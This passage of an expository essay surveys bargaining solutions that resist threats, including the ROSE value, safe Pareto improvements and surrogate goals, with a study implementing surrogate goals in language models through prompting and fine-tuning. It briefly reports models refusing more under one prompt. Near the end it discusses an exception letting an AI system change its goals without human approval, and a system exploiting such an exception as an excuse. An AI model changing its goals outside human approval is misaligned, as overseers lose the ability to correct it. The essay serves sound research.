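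Equal sacrifice doesn't remove the reward for weapons here, because Ann and Ben can pay each other without loss. From the threat point of (2, 0), Ann could get at most 12 and Ben at most 10. If each gives up 5, the result is (7, 5) again. To remove the reward, they have to change the threat point.

### Falling back on an equilibrium

In Nash's theory, Ann's only reason for committing to attack if the talks fail is that the commitment gets her a better deal. Diffractor's first proposal was to require the disagreement point to be a Nash equilibrium of the original game and split the gain from agreement equally. If the talks failed, each player would then be doing what was best for them, given what the other was doing.

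Ann and Ben's only equilibrium is mutual peace, so they stay at (6, 6) however much harm Ann could do. The hot-dog vendors still get (440, 240), because the strategies they threatened were already their equilibrium.

Diffractor preferred to use a correlated equilibrium, in which the players coordinate through a shared random device. The device draws a combination of actions from a lottery that everyone knows, and sends each player a private instruction on which action to take. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another one, and computers can find correlated equilibria quickly, which isn't true of Nash equilibria in general.

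But there may be many equilibria of either kind. In the game of hard and soft demands, (7, 5) and (5, 7) are both equilibria, and a lottery can produce any average between them. None of these outcomes wastes anything, so agreement adds no gain to split, and the choice of disagreement point determines the final division. If Ann and Ben meet repeatedly, taking turns to attack can also be an equilibrium. It gives them about (4, 3), and splitting the gain from there equally gives (6.5, 5.5), so Ann's stronger weapon again gets her a larger share.

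A small change in preferences can also change the equilibrium abruptly. Suppose Ann comes to enjoy attacking, so that it raises her payoff by 0.01 instead of lowering it by 1. The only equilibrium is now for her to attack and Ben to stay peaceful, with payoffs of (6.01, 1). Splitting the gain from there gives her about 8.5 and Ben about 3.5. Because this small change benefits her so much, she might try to make herself enjoy attacking. A commenter on Diffractor's post raised this kind of objection but didn't give it much weight, since players may have reasons to alter their preferences under the coco value too.

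Rong and Halpern (2014), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, avoided choosing one equilibrium by comparing each player's payoff with the most that player could get if the other always made a best reply. They preferred the outcome that makes the smaller of the two players' margins over this benchmark as large as possible.

In Treutlein's two-player example, the column player has an action, a₃, that is useful only as a threat, and Nash's theory leads to (2.5, 4.75). Rong and Halpern's method instead selects (4, 4), because each player's benchmark is 3. The threat has no effect because a₃ is never a best reply. But when Rong and Halpern added side payments, they found that their solution and the coco value have similar formulas and differ in only one axiom. Both formulas use minmax values, which depend on how much harm the other player can do.

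With three players, an equilibrium can be a poor disagreement point even if it is unique. Treutlein gave an example in which two players pursue separate projects that happen to benefit a third, with payoffs of (5, 5, 15). If the two work together, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. Even the best agreement that gives the third player at least 15 leaves the other two with much less than 8 each, so they would rather leave it.

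### When one player acts and the other pays

Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. It is easiest to understand when only one player can act. Suppose Ben can only offer payments, while Ann can either leave him alone, for payoffs of (6, 6), or attack him, for (5, 1). The coco value is (8, 4).

Let M be the most Ann can get without being paid, and let s be the largest total Ann and Ben can get together. The ROSE value gives Ann M and Ben s − M. Ben pays Ann just enough to make the jointly best action as good for her as her favourite. Here M is 6 and s is 12, and Ann's favourite is already the jointly best action, so Ben pays nothing and the result is (6, 6).

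Diffractor proved that no other division in games of this kind satisfies five axioms. Three of them also lead to the coco value: Pareto optimality, the axiom about redundant strategies, and monotonicity, which the proof needs only for the acting player. The other two are:

- **Security.** Each player gets at least what they can guarantee on their own.
- **Threat resistance.** Letting players destroy each other's payoffs, at no cost to themselves, changes nothing.

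The coco value satisfies the security axiom but not threat resistance.

The proof starts with an easier game and changes it into the real one. For Ann and Ben, it goes like this:

1. Give Ann a button that produces (6, 6), along with any of her real actions that give Ben at least 6. Staying peaceful is the only one. Ann can guarantee herself 6, Ben can't get less than 6, and the largest total is 12. The value must be (6, 6).
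2. Let Ann also destroy any amount of either player's payoff. By threat resistance, the value is still (6, 6).
3. Give Ann back her attack. She could already produce (5, 1) by pressing the button and destroying 1 of her own payoff and 5 of Ben's. The attack is therefore redundant, and the value doesn't change.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy, which leaves the original game. Ann has lost options, so her value can't rise above 6. But she can still guarantee 6 by staying peaceful, so she gets exactly that, and Ben gets the rest of the 12.

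The general proof is the same, with M and s − M in place of the two sixes.

The ROSE value also avoids the abrupt change that an equilibrium can cause. If attacking raised Ann's payoff by 0.01, M would be 6.01 and the result would be (6.01, 5.99). Ben would pay Ann 0.01, the amount she would give up by not attacking.

### Two armed players

When both players can act, Diffractor supposes that a coin toss decides who has the initiative. If Ann has it, she commits to a strategy and expects Ben to reply with whatever is best for him. She then offers him just enough to choose the reply that is best for the two of them together. The most she can make in this way is her extractable surplus:

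E(Ann) = the maximum, over Ann's strategies, of (the largest total Ben's reply can produce − the most Ben can get for himself).

Ben then makes an offer of his own. He promises Ann exactly E(Ann) if they switch to the outcome with the largest total, s, and keeps the remaining s − E(Ann). If Ben has the initiative, he gets E(Ben) and Ann gets s − E(Ben). Averaging the two cases gives the ROSE values:

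- Ann gets s/2 + (E(Ann) − E(Ben))/2
- Ben gets s/2 − (E(Ann) − E(Ben))/2

The formula is the coco value's with one change. The coco value compares the players' payoffs in a fight, while the ROSE value compares what each could extract from the other. For the original game:

| Committed strategy | Largest total after the reply | Most the other player can get | Extractable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
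| **Ann stays peaceful** | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| **Ann attacks** | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| **Ben stays peaceful** | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| **Ben attacks** | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Both do best by staying peaceful, so E(Ann) and E(Ben) are both 6 and the result is (6, 6).

If Ann's attack costs Ben 15 instead of 5, the largest total after she attacks falls from 6 to −4, and the most Ben can get falls from 1 to −9. The difference between the two is still 5, so the ROSE value stays at (6, 6), while the coco value moves to (12, 0). Under the ROSE value, neither player would pay anything for the bigger weapon.

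Diffractor's general theorem concerns a "destruction game", in which each player can destroy up to some fixed amount of every other player's payoff while taking any other action, without reducing their own payoff. The limits can be large or small and can differ between players. The ROSE value is the same as in the game without this power, because destroying some of Ben's payoff lowers the total and his best payoff by the same amount.

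The rule depends heavily on the assumption that the player without the initiative makes a best reply. A cleverer Ben could adopt a policy for responding to Ann, then Ann could adopt a policy for responding to policies, and so on. Diffractor thought that at the higher levels of this contest, everyone ends up with some version of "I'll hurt you unless you let me win", and so stopped at the lowest level. Stopping there is a sensible way to design a rule that doesn't reward threats, but it doesn't explain why Ann would accept the rule if she could commit in advance. Diffractor also acknowledged not having derived the rule from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

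It is also unclear whether the ROSE value is the only reasonable rule of its kind. The uniqueness proof covers games with a single acting player. Diffractor later adapted it to two acting players, but wasn't satisfied with the axioms it then needed because they were no longer obvious.

### The baker's problem

The ROSE value can also be hard on people who threaten nobody. In a game from Kalai and Kalai, one player can decline to help another, for (0, 0), or make a sacrifice, for (−1, 3). The three approaches give different results:

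- In equilibrium, the first player declines and the result is (0, 0).
- The coco value is (1, 1). The first player makes the sacrifice and the second pays 2.
- The ROSE value is (0, 2). The second player pays only 1, which just covers the cost of the sacrifice.

The ROSE value gives the first player none of the gain, although there would be no gain without them. The third step of the uniqueness proof shows why. In this game the button would produce (0, 2), so declining to help has the same payoffs as pressing the button and then destroying 2 of the other player's payoff. The axioms depend only on payoffs, so withholding a benefit is equivalent to destroying one under them.

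A reader of Diffractor's work objected with the example of a baker who has made some bread and can either give it to a customer or bin it. Under the ROSE value, the customer should pay one cent, and the reader asked how an honest baker is then supposed to make a living.

The same reader suggested that the baker should phone the customer before baking. If the ingredients cost $1 and the customer is sure to want the bread, they agree on a price of $1.01. If there is only an even chance, they can agree on $2.02, payable only if the customer wants the bread. This stops the baker from losing money, but the customer still gets nearly all the gain.

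The baker does better if the players' possible actions include insisting on a price. Suppose the bread costs $1 to make and is worth $3 to the customer. The baker can extract the whole $2 surplus by insisting on $3, and the customer can do the same by insisting on $1. Their extractable surpluses are equal, so the ROSE value splits the gain equally and the price is $2. Diffractor gives a similar result for a widget that is worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer, which should sell for $9.

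### Threats that spoil only some replies

Insisting on a price makes every reply except the one you want unattractive to the other player. Violent threats can work the same way. The destruction theorem doesn't cover such threats, because in the destruction game a player burns the same amount whatever the others do.

For example, suppose Ben chooses between two plans. Plan A gives Ann 2 and himself 8, and plan B gives Ann 5 and himself 3. If Ann can't act, the ROSE value is (2, 8). Now suppose she can sabotage plan A, which would leave her payoff at 2 but lower Ben's to −92. If she commits to sabotaging it, Ben's best reply is plan B. The largest total is then 8 and the most Ben can get is 3, so she can extract 5 instead of 2. The ROSE value becomes (3.5, 6.5).

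Ann would gain 1.5 from the sabotage whether it harmed Ben by 10, 100 or 1,000. That is half the difference between what plans B and A give her. Diffractor concluded more generally that such threats still benefit the threatener, but in proportion to what the threatener stands to gain from the reply they force, not to the harm threatened. Ann gains more from this threat under the coco value, which moves from (2, 8) to (6, 4).

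This limit is much less reassuring if Ann can force Ben to reply with a payment. Suppose she has a device that attacks Ben unless he pays her 5, and we count his payment as an action in the game. The largest total is still 12, and Ben can get at most 1 whether he pays or not, so Ann can extract 11. If Ben has no such device, the ROSE value is (8.5, 3.5). If he has one that attacks unless Ann pays him 3, he can extract 9 and the result is (7, 5), the same as the coco value.

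The size of the weapon then matters again. If Ann's device would do 15 units of harm, she can demand 15 and extract 21, and the result is (12, 0). When both players have conditional devices, the formula reduces to Shapley's old method, which uses the players' security levels. So under the ROSE value, players don't profit from the mere power to destroy, but they can still profit from extortion if they can build the demand into the weapon. It is hard to see a reason to forbid Ann's demand if we let the baker insist on a price.

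Diffractor knew that conditional threats were a weakness, which is why the axiom guarantees only "resistance". A first attempt at a stronger solution turned out to have the same weakness. Diffractor then reported another solution that provably avoids it, but said much work remained.

### More than two players

Harsanyi's method for larger groups treats a team and its opponents as two large players. This works for the coco value but not for the ROSE value. If players join a team one at a time and each gets whatever they add to its value, a player's Shapley value is the average of what they get over all possible orders.

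Diffractor's counterexample is a house with a bomb in it. If the bomb explodes, everyone gets 0, including the bomb, which counts as a player. If it doesn't explode, the bomb gets −1, so someone has to put a dollar into it to stop it from exploding. Each housemate would lose much more than a dollar in an explosion.

The bomb lowers the value of any team it joins by 1, because that team must then pay it, unless it joins first or last, when it adds 0. With ten housemates there are eleven players, so the bomb's average contribution is −9/11, or about −0.82. The bomb blows up the house because the housemates have agreed to pay it less than the 0 it can guarantee itself by exploding.

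The final version of the ROSE value drops the teams and puts all the players in a random order of initiative. Players with more initiative take what they can from those with less, after giving them just enough to cooperate. Each later player who joins keeps whatever gain they add. Averaging over all the orders gives the ROSE value, which for two players is the formula above.

Diffractor proved that this version gives every player at least their security level and at most the highest payoff they could reach without side payments. Both limits are 0 for the bomb, so it gets exactly 0 and the housemates pay the dollar. Both limits are also 0 for the player who can make a sacrifice in Kalai and Kalai's game, so under this rule someone who can do an enormous amount for others but nothing for themselves is never paid more than their costs.

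### When the players can't pay each other

Without side payments, the ROSE value becomes a way of choosing points on the Pareto frontier. Suppose two players have to agree on an outcome, and each gets 0 if they don't. The frontier runs in straight lines from (4, 10) to (8, 8) and then to (10, 4). The most either player can get without making the other walk away is 10.

At a ROSE point, both players give up the same amount compared with their best outcome. The amounts are measured at the local exchange rate, meaning the rate at which one player's payoff rises as the other's falls along the frontier. This is a relative of the equal-sacrifice rule. Three points qualify here:

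- At (7, 8.5), the first player gives up 3 and the second gives up 1.5. On this stretch of the frontier, 2 units for the first player trade for 1 unit for the second, so the sacrifices are equal.
- At (8.5, 7), the roles are reversed.
- At (8, 8), both give up 2. Several exchange rates fit the corner, including one for one.

The ROSE points don't move if disagreement becomes more painful, but the outcome of Nash's product rule can. If the second player would get −20 instead of 0 when the talks fail, that outcome moves from (8, 8) to (10, 4). The disagreement point affects the ROSE points only when it limits what the other side can ask for. For example, if the second player could get 6 by walking away, the first player could hope for 9 at most.

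Diffractor also showed that every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose the outcome, which here gives each an average of 7. The winner may choose any outcome but must break ties in the loser's favor, which rules out spite. This suggests a simple test for real negotiations, which is whether each player gets at least as much as they would on average from the toss. The (10, 4) outcome fails because the second player gets 4 instead of 7. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) had earlier used a similar coin toss as the disagreement outcome.

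Having three ROSE points reopens the dispute, since each player prefers a different one. Diffractor suggested bargaining again over which to choose, and repeating this if necessary, with less at stake in each round. A reader replied that the players might never reach the frontier this way, and that one stubborn player could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount still in dispute. It also isn't certain that every game without side payments has a ROSE point. Diffractor proved a general existence theorem for solutions of this type, but the ROSE value doesn't meet one of its conditions.

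Others have done little with the idea since. *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (ProgramCrafter, 2024) sketched one variant that gives different weights to different sequences of decisions, and another in which some value is lost when players transfer it. ProgramCrafter didn't know which weights would be natural, and no one answered the question.

### Whether threat power should count

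Some readers rejected the complaint that started this search. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, wasn't convinced that the coco value has a problem. She attributed people's dislike of its threats to empathy and morality. In her view, empathy is already part of a player's payoffs and makes some threats less attractive, while morality reflects a bargain that people have already reached. Imagining every possible threat means imagining scrapping all existing agreements and starting again. Hardly anyone wants that, but this doesn't show that the coco value is the wrong ideal.

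Empathy weakens threats, but it disadvantages the person who feels it. Suppose that hurting Ben would distress Ann enough to lower her payoff by another 2.5. Her attack would then lower her payoff by 3.5 in total, and her threat would be worth 0.75 instead of 2. If Ben has no such feelings, his threat is still worth 1. The coco value becomes (5.75, 6.25), so Ann now pays Ben, even though his weapon is weaker.

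Kosoy's point about morality is stronger, and it fits what Anbarci and colleagues found. They suggested that diplomats who condemn threats, even hypocritically, help maintain a norm that saves everyone money. Ann does better at (7, 5) than at (6, 6), so on a single occasion she has no reason to support a rule under which weapons don't count. But if the alternative is the arms race at the start of this section, she gets 3, and she and Ben would both prefer (6, 6). A norm against threats can therefore benefit people who are good at making them. If she and Ben could instead sign an enforceable limit on weapons, Ann would do better to sign it and keep her 7.

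A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* also defended the threat point. Diffractor had argued that a harsh disagreement point isn't credible, because a player who reached it would wish they had committed to something else. The commenter replied that Diffractor was judging the policy by how it looks after it has failed. Under functional decision theory, committing to a harsh response may be the best policy because of the deal it brings about, even if the agent would regret it if talks broke down.

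This reply is awkward for anyone who thinks that Ben should refuse to pay, because he also follows a policy that he would regret in the one case where it fails, when Ann threatens him anyway. Such regret is not an argument against her threat unless it is also an argument against his refusal. The policies should be judged by whether they work against each other, and Ann's threat works only if Ben abandons his refusal.

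The commenters also considered basing the disagreement point on what happens when bargaining breaks down. The players could then be sure that agreement was better than the alternative. But players who reach an agreement never find out what would have happened without one. One suggestion was therefore to accept that some negotiations will fail and to use the results as evidence.

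## Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Some negotiations will fail whichever rule Ann and Ben favour, because they may disagree about what is fair, or each may commit before seeing the other's commitment. They can still try to make failure less destructive. This is hard to do without also changing how they bargain, since people with less to fear from a fight may take more risks.

### Replacing the fight

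In the game of hard and soft demands, Ann and Ben attack each other if both make hard demands. Suppose each sends an agent to choose instead, and neither Ann nor Ben can predict what the agents will do. Ann and Ben can agree in advance that if both agents make hard demands, nobody will attack and Ben will pay Ann 1. They reward the agents as if Ann and Ben had attacked each other.

| Agents' choices | Original result | New result |
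|---|---|---|
| **Both soft** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| **Only Ann's is hard** | 7, 5 | 7, 5 |
| **Only Ben's is hard** | 5, 7 | 5, 7 |
| **Both hard** | 2, 0 | 7, 5 |

Neither Ann nor Ben can lose from this change if the agents choose as they would have without it. In the mixed equilibrium, the agents clash in one of every 24 encounters on average, and the change raises the expected payoffs from 5.75 and 5.83 to about 5.96 and 6.04. These add up to 12, so nothing is wasted. The gain is larger when clashes are more common. With hard demands of 11 and 9, the agents clash in five of every eight encounters, and the expected payoffs rise from 3.5 and 2.25 to 6.625 and 5.375.

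Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, developed the general idea. Let Π(G) be the outcome that the agents reach when their principals, the people they act for, tell them to play game G. New instructions G′ are a safe Pareto improvement on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every principal i, with certainty,

where uᵢ is the principal's own payoff, which may differ from the agent's reward. The improvement is strict if at least one principal has some chance of gaining.

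A change is "safe" if the principals can accept it without forecasting what their agents will do. Agreeing to toss a coin to decide whose agent is hard does require a forecast. If Ben expects Ann's agent to back down, he expects 7 without the coin and 6 with it, so he will refuse to toss it. Ann may refuse for the same reason. Both can accept the change in the table whatever they expect, because it helps them if the agents clash and otherwise makes no difference.

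To show that a change is safe, one still has to assume something about how the agents behave. Oesterheld and Conitzer made two assumptions:

- Agents never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action from the game doesn't affect their choices.
- Once all such actions are gone, agents play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent, or isomorphic, if relabelling the actions and changing the zero and unit of each player's payoffs turns one into the other.

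Ann and Ben's agents face the same rewards as before, so by the second assumption they will be hard in the new game whenever they would have been hard in the old one.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or hold back, with or without an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If both demand it without armies, each gets 1. But an unarmed country loses 5 if the other is armed, so both normally arm. For a safe improvement, both countries tell their negotiators to stay unarmed and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war. The negotiators then face the same choice as before, but if both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

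Neither country can safely disarm alone, so each makes its instructions depend on the other's, as in a program equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that such instructions can support any safe improvement in equilibrium if the original way of playing gives each principal at least their security level.

### Why the agents must bargain as before

Suppose Ann and Ben choose for themselves, knowing that a clash will lead to (7, 5). Ann now does better by being hard whatever Ben does, and against a hard Ann, Ben gets 5 whether he is hard or soft. The result is always (7, 5), so Ben's expected payoff falls from 5.83 to 5 and the change no longer benefits him.

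Making fights milder can even hurt both players. Suppose a fight gives (4, 4) instead of (2, 0). If Ann and Ben kept their old probabilities, they would expect about 5.83 and 6. But in the mixed equilibrium of the new game, each is hard half the time, so they fight in a quarter of their encounters. Each then expects only 5.5, less than when fights were more destructive.

The agents' rewards therefore have to preserve the original penalty for a clash. Even then, the agents may know that the fight isn't real and behave differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledged that their theory leaves out labels and context, which can affect how people coordinate, as Schelling had argued. They also noted that the first assumption becomes implausible if the agents can make further commitments of their own or will meet repeatedly.

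### Keeping the stakes real

Another approach changes the principals' real payoffs while preserving the structure of the game, so that nobody has to pretend. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) requires each player's new payoff to equal m times the old one plus b, where m is positive and both numbers are the same for every outcome. It also requires that no outcome get worse for anyone.

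Their example is a game of Chicken between two players who can each dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives payoffs of (8, 0). Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so the second player has no reason to do it in the original game. But it produces a larger total payoff than any other action, so the players can use it to improve the results. They first commit to what they will do for each possible pair of tokens, and then each writes down "dare" or "swerve" only as a token.

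| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5. For instance, if only the first player writes "dare", the first dares, the second concedes, and the first pays the second 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of the original crash and a 7/12 chance of (3, 3). They keep some risk of the crash because removing it would give them a reason to dare more often.

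This method fails for the hard and soft demands. The outcomes (6, 6), (7, 5) and (5, 7) are already on the frontier, so the new payoffs there must equal the old ones. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so a clash must still give (2, 0).

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to involve an outsider. Suppose Ann and Ben sell someone the right to collect 10 from them if both choose hard. If that happens, they stay at peace, hand over 10 of their 12, and keep 2 and 0. A buyer who expects this once in 24 times would pay up to about 0.42 for the right. If Ann and Ben share that price equally, each gains about 0.21 in every outcome, and their expected payoffs are again 5.96 and 6.04. But a clash now leaves them as badly off as a fight would have, so they have no new reason to choose hard. The buyer would have to trust them not to take the money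 and then secretly arrange to avoid clashes.

With outside buyers, such improvements exist essentially whenever the players' total payoff varies between outcomes. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, their extensions, especially payments between the players, produced more and larger improvements than earlier methods.

### Surrogate goals

So far, both sides have had to agree to the change, but sometimes one side can act alone. In another example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two robots share a resource. One tries to steal it, so the other guards it. The first robot's owner forbids it to steal, but tells it to value its remaining options as it would have valued the corresponding thefts. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource. Whichever projects the robots choose, each owner gains at least 1.

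A surrogate goal is a way for a potential target to do something similar about threats. The target gives their agent an extra goal that the target doesn't ultimately care about, in the hope that threateners will threaten that instead. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), coined the term and compared the extra goal to a honeypot. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently suggested something similar. (The Center is a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems.)

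Suppose Ann can bind herself to attack unless Ben pays her 3. Ben tells his agent to treat a threat by Ann to burn 1 unit of her own money, which is what an attack would cost her, exactly as seriously as a threat to attack. If the agent pays half the time, the expected payoffs are:

| Ann's threat | Ann expects | Ben expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To attack Ben** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| **To burn her own money** | 7 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

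Ben still pays as often as before, but he gains because a refusal no longer harms him. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this leaves Ann no worse off, and it doesn't require them to agree about what is fair.

But Ann also gains nothing by switching, so she may as well keep threatening to attack. Ben can give her a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of attack, or by having it respond to a slightly cheaper surrogate threat. If burning 0.9 works as well as an attack that costs Ann 1, her expected payoff is 7.05 with the surrogate threat and 7 with the original.

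She may still refuse if she doubts that Ben's agent really cares about her burning money, which Ben himself would be happy to watch. If she suspects that the agent will secretly follow his real preferences, she will expect it to ignore the surrogate threat and will return to the original one. Ben therefore has to make a credible commitment that will work against his own interest once she has made the surrogate threat.

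Ben may also misjudge how much attacking would hurt her. Baumann (2019) examined this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*. A threat can damage the threatener's reputation or provoke other people, and the target may not know how much the threatener minds. Baumann wanted a surrogate goal to attract the threats while being "threatener-neutral", which roughly means leaving the threatener neither better nor worse off. This uncertainty makes it hard to achieve both.

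For example, suppose Ben sets the surrogate cost at 0.9 and his agent gives in 30% of the time. If an attack would cost Ann only 0.5, she will keep threatening to attack, because attacking costs her less than carrying out the surrogate threat. If an attack would cost her 2, threatening it is worthwhile only if the agent gives in more than 40% of the time, so without the surrogate goal she would not threaten Ben at all. But the surrogate threat is worthwhile if the agent gives in more than about 23% of the time, so she makes it, and Ben's expected payoff falls from 6 to 5.1.

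### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

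The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it normally gave in to the ordinary one. The researchers tried four methods:

- They explained surrogate goals in the prompt and told the model to follow one.
- They fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples. It learned to answer surrogate threats with responses to the matching ordinary threats.
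- They split the task into three separate requests. The first asks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the second asks the model to rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and the third asks for a response to the rewritten message.
- They used the same three steps, but fine-tuned the model for the rewriting.

The three-step method deals well with the problem of keeping bargaining behavior unchanged. The model that decides whether to give in is shown only an ordinary threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless.

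Fine-tuning matched the normal responses best, with the three-step method a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. This ranking was the same across the models. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from the more capable GPT-4.

A model with a surrogate goal might also start protecting money when nobody is making a threat, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 further scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that the model would prevent it.

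| Method | Approximate change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Three steps** | at most 1–5, depending on the model |
| **Simple prompt, with written reasoning** | just over 5 |
| **Fine-tuning** | 9 |
| **Simple prompt, without written reasoning** | more than 10 |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus's scores much worse, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. It didn't affect GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements about values and personality.

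Oesterheld and colleagues favoured the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects. It didn't work well with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that the researchers got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The tests were also simpler than real cases. The models could only give in or refuse, while real targets can also retaliate, call the police or run advertisements of their own. Each surrogate threat in the tests had an obvious ordinary counterpart, but in practice it may be unclear what the matching response would be. The experiments also didn't include a threatener who could choose between an ordinary threat and a surrogate one, so they don't show whether surrogate goals would deflect any threats. The models are several generations old. Newer ones may follow such instructions better, but they may also be better at noticing that a surrogate threat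 is harmless.

### Reasons to take part

A change that would benefit everyone if they all adopted it may still not appeal to any single player. Ann may fear that Ben will bargain harder if she agrees to make a clash less damaging. They may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Ann would like to replace the fight at (2, 0) with (7, 5), while Ben would prefer (5, 7), so they face the original bargaining problem again.

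DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied players who submit programs that can read each other. Each player chooses the program that seems best given their possibly mistaken beliefs about the other's program. A "renegotiation program" contains an ordinary bargaining program as its default. If the two defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both players. If the proposals match, the programs carry out the new outcome. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

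If Ann is certain that Ben's program won't treat hers worse for allowing renegotiation, she can't do worse by using a renegotiation program. She gets what she would have got without it if the proposals don't match, and at least as much if they do.

To make a match more likely, each program can offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule known to both players selects an outcome from the overlap that the players can't both improve on within it. After a clash, Ann could accept every outcome that gives Ben exactly 5 and her at least 5, while Ben could accept every outcome that gives her exactly 5 and him at least 5. These sets overlap at (5, 5), so that is where they end up. (They can reach it by agreeing on peace and each giving up 1, or by holding a lottery that includes a small chance of a fight.)

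Ann can make this offer without rewarding Ben for being hard against her, because he would also get 5 by giving in. If she offered (6, 6) after every clash, being hard would get him 6 instead of 5.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, players always have reason to make offers of this kind. Each player then gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for them. In this game, the efficient outcomes run from (7, 5) to (5, 7), so each gets at least 5. Incompatible demands can then waste at most 2 of the total payoff of 12, compared with 10 if Ann and Ben fight.

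The guarantee is much weaker when the players can make greedy demands. If Ann demands 11 and Ben demands 9, the efficient outcomes run from (11, 1) to (3, 9), so Ann can be sure of only 3 and Ben of only 1. That is 1 more each than they would get from fighting, and 8 of the 12 may go to waste. The theorem guarantees each player at least what they would get by giving in completely, but extreme demands can make that amount very small. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that this minimum can't be raised in general, because players with certain beliefs will accept nothing better.

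The proof requires players to be certain that others won't punish them for making these offers. They must also be able to read each other's programs exactly and know all the payoffs. Making the offers is only guaranteed to be at least as good as not making them, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that indifferent players make them.

### What remains unsettled

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, by DiGiovanni, lists several gaps in this theory. One of the most important is whether players will demand more because they expect a safe improvement to protect them. If Ann and Ben know from the start that a clash will lead to (5, 5), neither loses anything by being hard. Against a soft opponent, each gets 7 by being hard and 6 by being soft. Against a hard opponent, each gets 5 either way. Both may then always be hard and get 5, which is less than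 the 5.75 and 5.83 they would expect with real fights.

Ben might therefore agree to take part only if Ann's demands don't depend on his participation. The agenda distinguishes two versions of this condition. "Participation independence" requires Ann to demand what she would have demanded if Ben hadn't taken part. "Foreknowledge independence" requires her to demand what she would have demanded if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. Suppose Ann expects Ben to take part and demands 7 whether or not he does, but would have demanded 6 if she had known that he wouldn't. She satisfies the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the second is necessary.

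The answer affects when a player should adopt a surrogate goal. An agent that already has the goal cares about surrogate threats, so it has a reason not to provoke them with inflated demands. If its owner sets the demands first and adds the goal later, the owner can make aggressive demands knowing that the threats will be harmless. A player may therefore need to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

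The basic argument for safe improvements also has a gap. Oesterheld and Conitzer compared the new instructions with the default of telling agents to play the original game, but principals have other options. Ben might do better than under either set of instructions by telling his agent that backing down is as bad as a fight, if this makes Ann's agent back down instead. So even if an improvement beats the default, he may not choose it. DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to close the gap by finding changes that help players whatever programs they start with, but their result depends on the beliefs described above and assumes that players commit independently of each other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without the independence assumption, but says that it needs more careful checking.

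The 2024 algorithm also has a flaw, because it offers the fallback outcome to anyone who uses the same general kind of program, even someone who became more aggressive because of the offer. Withholding the offer from such players seems to solve the problem, but nobody has yet confirmed this formally. Players would then have to verify what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances, which may be difficult outside an idealised model. A surrogate goal might be easier to check, because the other side would only need to verify that the agent has the goal and is free to act on it.

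DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a developer might strictly forbid a system from changing its goals without human approval. If humans were dead or out of reach, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case. It would have to be very narrow, because a system that wanted to change its goals for other reasons could try to use it as an excuse.

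## What happens in experiments when both sides can do harm

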